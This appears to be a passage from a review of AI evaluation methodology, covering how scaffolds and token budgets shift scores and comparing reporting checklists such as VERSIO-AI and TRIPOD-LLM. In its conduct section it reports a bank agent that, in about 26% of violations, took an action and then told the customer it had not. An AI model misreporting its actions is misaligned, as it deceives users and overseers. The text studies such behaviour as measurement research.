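Averaged over the four models, scores differed by only 4.8 points across the five scaffolds. But Qwen 3.8 Flash Next got 93.6% of cases right in its best scaffold and 82.1% in its worst, which moved it from first to last among the models. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash stayed between 87.8% and 89.7% in all five. Making the model search for the rules, instead of including the manual in the prompt, lowered Qwen's score by 7.6 points and raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's by 5.1. The evidence that scaffolds affect models differently is suggestive but not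 conclusive (p = 0.07), and the experiment covers only mid-sized models with reasoning switched off.

In one scaffold, which is relevant to the checking hypothesis, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before the bank carried it out, and violations fell from 9.6% of cases to 6.4%. The reviewer helped most with disputed payments, where the share of correct cases rose from 69% to 88%. For requests to cancel a loan within 14 days, the share stayed at 67%. Huyut suggests that the reviewer miscounts the days just as the agent does. That can't be the whole explanation, because disputed payments also have a time limit, though the 13-month limit may be easier to judge.

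*Safety Under Scaffolding* found that one scaffold, map-reduce, moved models' scores in opposite directions on the same questions. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Some of the change may come from the form of the question, because splitting it usually removed the multiple-choice options. In a separate experiment, asking similar questions without options changed most of the scores by 5 to 20 points. The study's other two scaffolds changed average scores by less than a point.

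### What "stronger" means for conduct

For capability, the strongest configuration is the one with the highest score, but conduct has no equivalent single measure. A bank agent that refuses every request never approves a forbidden payment, but it is useless to customers. Huyut therefore counted violations and wrongful refusals separately. The reviewer was a clear improvement because violations fell and wrongful refusals did not rise. If it had prevented 20 violations and caused 20 wrongful refusals, whether it was an improvement would depend on how much harm each kind of mistake did.

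A safety evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour may want to test the configuration in which the model behaves worst. GPT-5.6 Sol's 106 refusals on Cybench lowered its capability score, but a company trying to prevent cyberattacks might consider them good behaviour.

Measured conduct also depends on what the grader reads. In about 26% of the violations Huyut reports, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. A grader who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

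### Which transfers researchers have tested

| Inference | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A gain from budget on one task predicts the gain on another | Tested on two security benchmarks, with no consistent pattern | Kassianik and colleagues |
| Tools that help with one task help equally with others | Tested and false for four kinds of forecast | Ye and colleagues |
| Gains depend on whether a model can check its work | Inferred from comparisons between tasks, with exceptions | Several studies |
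| A model's score alone predicts how well the public will do with it | Tested and false in a single trial, with models from 2024 | Bean and colleagues |
| AI tools save experienced developers time | Tested twice by METR; slower in early 2025, inconclusive later | Becker and colleagues; METR |
| A stronger configuration of the same model helps its users | Inferred; none of these trials tested it | None |
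| Behaviour through the API predicts behaviour in the chatbot | Tested in one small audit of delusional conversations; false for GPT-4o | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Conduct in one scaffold predicts conduct in another | Tested in two studies; roughly true on average for most scaffolds, but not for every model | Huyut; *Safety Under Scaffolding* |

For anyone who expects better elicitation to make AI more useful, the untested inference about users matters most. To test it, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a weak or a strong configuration of one model, then compare the difference in people's success with the difference in the model's success when it works alone. With 600 answers per group, as in Bean and colleagues' trial, they could reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points in people's success. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,500 answers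 per group.

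## What an evaluation should report

A gap measured on one task poorly predicts the gap on another, so readers can't apply a standard correction to a published score. They need to know which configuration produced it. Researchers have proposed checklists for papers, a disclosure card for scaffolds, and curves in place of single scores. Most of this information takes little effort to report, but nobody has yet shown that any of the proposals has changed what papers contain.

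### VERSIO-AI's 13 items

VERSIO-AI is the checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose alongside their audit. It has four blocks.

| Block | What a paper should state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identification | 1. Exact model version (**core**); 2. Provider and access route; 3. Dates of the test | A result for one version applies to everything sold under the same name |
| B. Tier and comparison | 4. Tier, and the reason for choosing it; 5. Whether the claim concerns the frontier, a product in use or one tier (**core**); 6. Any comparison group | A small model's failure is a limit of AI |
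| C. Configuration | 7. Reasoning on or off (**core**); 8. Reasoning effort; 9. Tools and retrieval; 10. Scaffold; 11. Prompting strategy | A low score from a weak setup is the model's best |
| D. Evaluation | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. How the conclusion follows from the evidence | A lucky run or an overstated conclusion is an established finding |

Item 5 is the least familiar. A paper that tests gpt-5.4-mini satisfies it if the paper presents the result as a finding about a product that people use, but not if it presents the result as the state of the frontier.

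Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals should reject a paper without review if it lacks any of the three core items. They estimate that reporting all three takes about 500 characters, or two sentences.

Gringras and Salahshoor's choice of core items is debatable. Under the checklist's companion specification, journals would instead reject papers that omit the model version or the test date, and they haven't reconciled that rule with the core items. They made reasoning the only core item on configuration because most recent papers omit it, but in their own audit fewer papers described tool use than reasoning. A paper about an agent could meet all three core requirements without naming the scaffold, even though the scaffold can change a score by tens of points. No item's title mentions a total token budget.

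### How it compares with two medical checklists

Two older checklists cover medical research. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues) covers studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate a language model. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) updates MI-CLEAR-LLM, a narrower checklist for tests of accuracy.

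| Checklist | Studies it covers | Length | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERSIO-AI | Tests of a named model on an applied task, in any field | 13 items | Version, date, tier, reasoning, tools, scaffold, and a conclusion that fits them |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Biomedical studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate a language model | 19 main items, 50 subitems | The whole paper, from title to discussion |
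| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Tests of a language model's accuracy in healthcare | 8 categories | Version, access route, exact prompts, repeated attempts, overlap between test and training data |

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that frameworks such as TRIPOD-LLM don't cover the most common kind of study, which tests an off-the-shelf model and involves no clinical trial or prediction model. This seems overstated for medicine, since TRIPOD-LLM's stated scope includes evaluating a language model, and 14 of its main items apply to every type of study. The case for a new checklist is stronger in law, programming and education, although *Reporting AI in education research* has already adapted TRIPOD-LLM to audit 220 education papers.

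VERSIO-AI and MI-CLEAR-LLM fill gaps in each other. MI-CLEAR-LLM doesn't list reasoning mode, tier or scaffold by name, and VERSIO-AI's item titles don't mention contamination. VERSIO-AI's item titles cover the prompting strategy, while MI-CLEAR-LLM calls for the full text of representative prompts, ready to copy and paste. The exact wording can matter. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study that used LI-RADS, a system for classifying liver findings, in which "Calculate the LI-RADS category" and "Determine the LI-RADS category" produced substantially different answers.

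Researchers may reasonably feel they have enough checklists. *AI in Healthcare* describes a review that found no universal, high-quality standard among 26 reporting guidelines for medical AI. More keep appearing, such as the 24-item *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, which covers only studies of medical summaries. Gringras and Salahshoor would prefer to add their items to an existing framework where one fits. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* recommends something similar for clinical trials, because CONSORT-AI, the standard for AI trials, has a single entry for the algorithm's version and TRIPOD-LLM's fuller list wasn't designed for trials.

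### Disclosing the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every benchmark result for an agent to come with a *Harness Card*, a structured description of the scaffold. The card covers the computer environment and step limits, the tools, how the scaffold fills and compresses the context, its rules for retrying and stopping, its logs, its checks on the answer, and which actions need human permission.

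The card would make it harder to credit a model with a gain that came from its scaffold. Suppose one company's agent scores 60% and another's 52%, and the cards show that only the first agent reruns failed tests before submitting. Readers would know that the model might not explain the 8-point difference, but they couldn't tell how many points the reruns had added. Measuring that requires running both models in the same scaffold or varying models and scaffolds together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept either design.

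They also propose measuring how agents deal with errors. One measure, the recovery rate, is the share of detected errors after which the agent makes progress again within 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps. The recovery rate could help explain why a scaffold scores badly, but they didn't calculate it in their own experiment.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop testers from picking whichever scaffold favours a particular model. Requiring one common scaffold would prevent that, but they worry that it would slow the development of better ones.

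### Reporting a curve over budgets

Even if a card states the token budget, readers can't tell what the model would have scored with a larger one. AISI therefore wants evaluations to report how the score changes as the budget grows.

Suppose two models both score 30% with 1 million tokens and 45% with 4 million. With 16 million, one scores 46% and the other 60%. A report that stopped at 4 million would show them as equal. The first model has nearly levelled off, so 46% is a fair estimate of what it can do in that scaffold. The second is still improving, so 60% is only a lower bound.

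No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a budget of 10 million, every model would have failed, and the report would not have shown whether a model lacked the ability or had just run out of tokens. AISI now also reports how reliably a model succeeds at each budget and how hard a task it can complete.

Testers who have run an evaluation at the largest budget can plot score against budget at almost no extra expense, because they can read the score at every smaller budget from the same runs. If they can't afford to continue until the score levels off, they can at least report that it was still rising when they stopped. For question sets like HealthBench, where scores level off early, a single score with its budget is probably enough.

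### Rewriting "AI fails at diagnosis"

Suppose the abstract of an invented study concludes that "AI fails at diagnosis". A more informative version might read:

> In May 2026, gpt-5.4-mini, a smaller model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, gave the correct diagnosis in 61 of 150 written cases (41%), compared with an average of 57% for three family doctors. The model ran through the API with reasoning off, no tools, one attempt per case and a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer. The study did not test larger models or other settings.

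The doctors' score replaces the word "fails", which means little without a definition of success. The settings show that the researchers didn't try several obvious improvements. A journalist could still write the old headline, but anyone who checked the abstract would see that the study didn't support it.

### What small research groups can afford

Describing a test takes little work, but running a stronger one may be expensive. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that if grants don't cover API access, only a few well-funded groups with close ties to industry may be able to test frontier models properly. They want funders to pay for access and to require disclosure from the researchers they fund. They don't estimate how much this would help, and a grant condition wouldn't affect research done without a grant.

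The number of tokens needed depends heavily on the task. Allowing 20,000 tokens for each of the 150 invented cases would take 3 million tokens, while AISI has allowed 50 million for a single cybersecurity attempt. Many groups could afford the first test but not a full set of cybersecurity attempts at that budget.

Free API access wouldn't cover the cost of the engineering, either. Epoch AI says that finding a host that runs an open model correctly is laborious and costly, and that access problems slow down academics and hobbyists in particular. But none of these disclosure rules requires a small group to test the frontier model. It can test a cheap one if it limits its conclusions to that model.

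### Settings that companies hide

Researchers can't report settings that a company conceals. VERSIO-AI requires only the most exact model name that the provider reveals, and MI-CLEAR-LLM requires hidden features such as system prompts and memory only "when known". For a chatbot, researchers can still record the subscription plan, the model name on the screen, the dates, and whether each question started a new conversation. The dates matter because, as Park and colleagues point out, a chatbot labelled "gpt-4o" could have been running any of three versions from 2024. Writing "unknown" for everything else helps readers distinguish a setting that the company hid from one that the researchers forgot to mention.

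Park and colleagues recommend the API for stand-alone questions, because a chatbot's earlier answers in a conversation can influence later ones. Using the API also makes a test easier to reproduce. But chatbots and APIs can give different scores, so researchers who want to know what chatbot users see should use the chatbot and open a new conversation for each question. REFINE, another checklist, has an item on whether researchers used a chat interface or an API and, if an API, what type of hosting it had.

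### Testing what ordinary people use

A study of patients who use a free chatbot should test that chatbot, but researchers who want to draw broader conclusions can report results for both a default and a strong configuration. If gpt-5.4-mini scored 41% by default and 63% on the same cases with high reasoning effort and web search, readers would know that the configuration gap was at least 22 points. Testing the best available model in its own strong configuration would also show the gap between models.

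Testing a second configuration in a trial with human participants could double the number of people needed. A reasonable compromise is to give the participants the default configuration and test the strong one only on the written cases. The paper would then have to make clear that the results on the written cases don't show how well patients would do with the stronger system.

### Whether anyone has adopted these rules

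No journal, conference or funder appears to require VERSIO-AI, a Harness Card or a curve over budgets, though a few journals require some kind of completed checklist for AI studies. Park is editor-in-chief of the *Korean Journal of Radiology*, which published the MI-CLEAR-LLM update, but the article doesn't mention any requirement to use MI-CLEAR-LLM. Gringras and Salahshoor were still inviting comments on their checklist in September 2026. AISI follows its own proposal by testing frontier models at several budgets, and it suggests that leading AI companies are also improving their practices.

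Some researchers use checklists voluntarily. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* includes a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist. Of the eight studies reviewed in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, one cited TRIPOD-LLM. That study was also the only one to report its system prompt, but it didn't give its prompts in full.

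There is no good evidence that checklists improve reporting. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared 124 radiology studies published before the TRIPOD-LLM checklist first appeared online in July 2024 with 122 published between then and the end of the year. The share that gave an exact model version barely changed, from 26.6% to 28.7%. The share that gave full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%, while more studies gave only examples of their prompts.

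These results don't show that checklists are useless. The later period lasted only five months, so researchers had probably submitted many of the papers before they could have seen TRIPOD-LLM. MI-CLEAR-LLM didn't appear until September. Suh and colleagues also measured what happened after a checklist became available, which may differ from what happens when a journal enforces one.

Even an enforced checklist might change how researchers describe a test without changing how they run it. A paper that states "reasoning off, no tools, one attempt" has disclosed those settings, even if they were poor choices. Having to report them might prompt some researchers to try a stronger setup, but nobody has tested this.

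A better study would compare a journal's papers from before and after it begins to require a checklist with papers from the same periods in similar journals that don't require one. It could examine what the papers disclose and which configurations the researchers choose. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, but they note that linking any change to the adoption of checklists would need a separate study.
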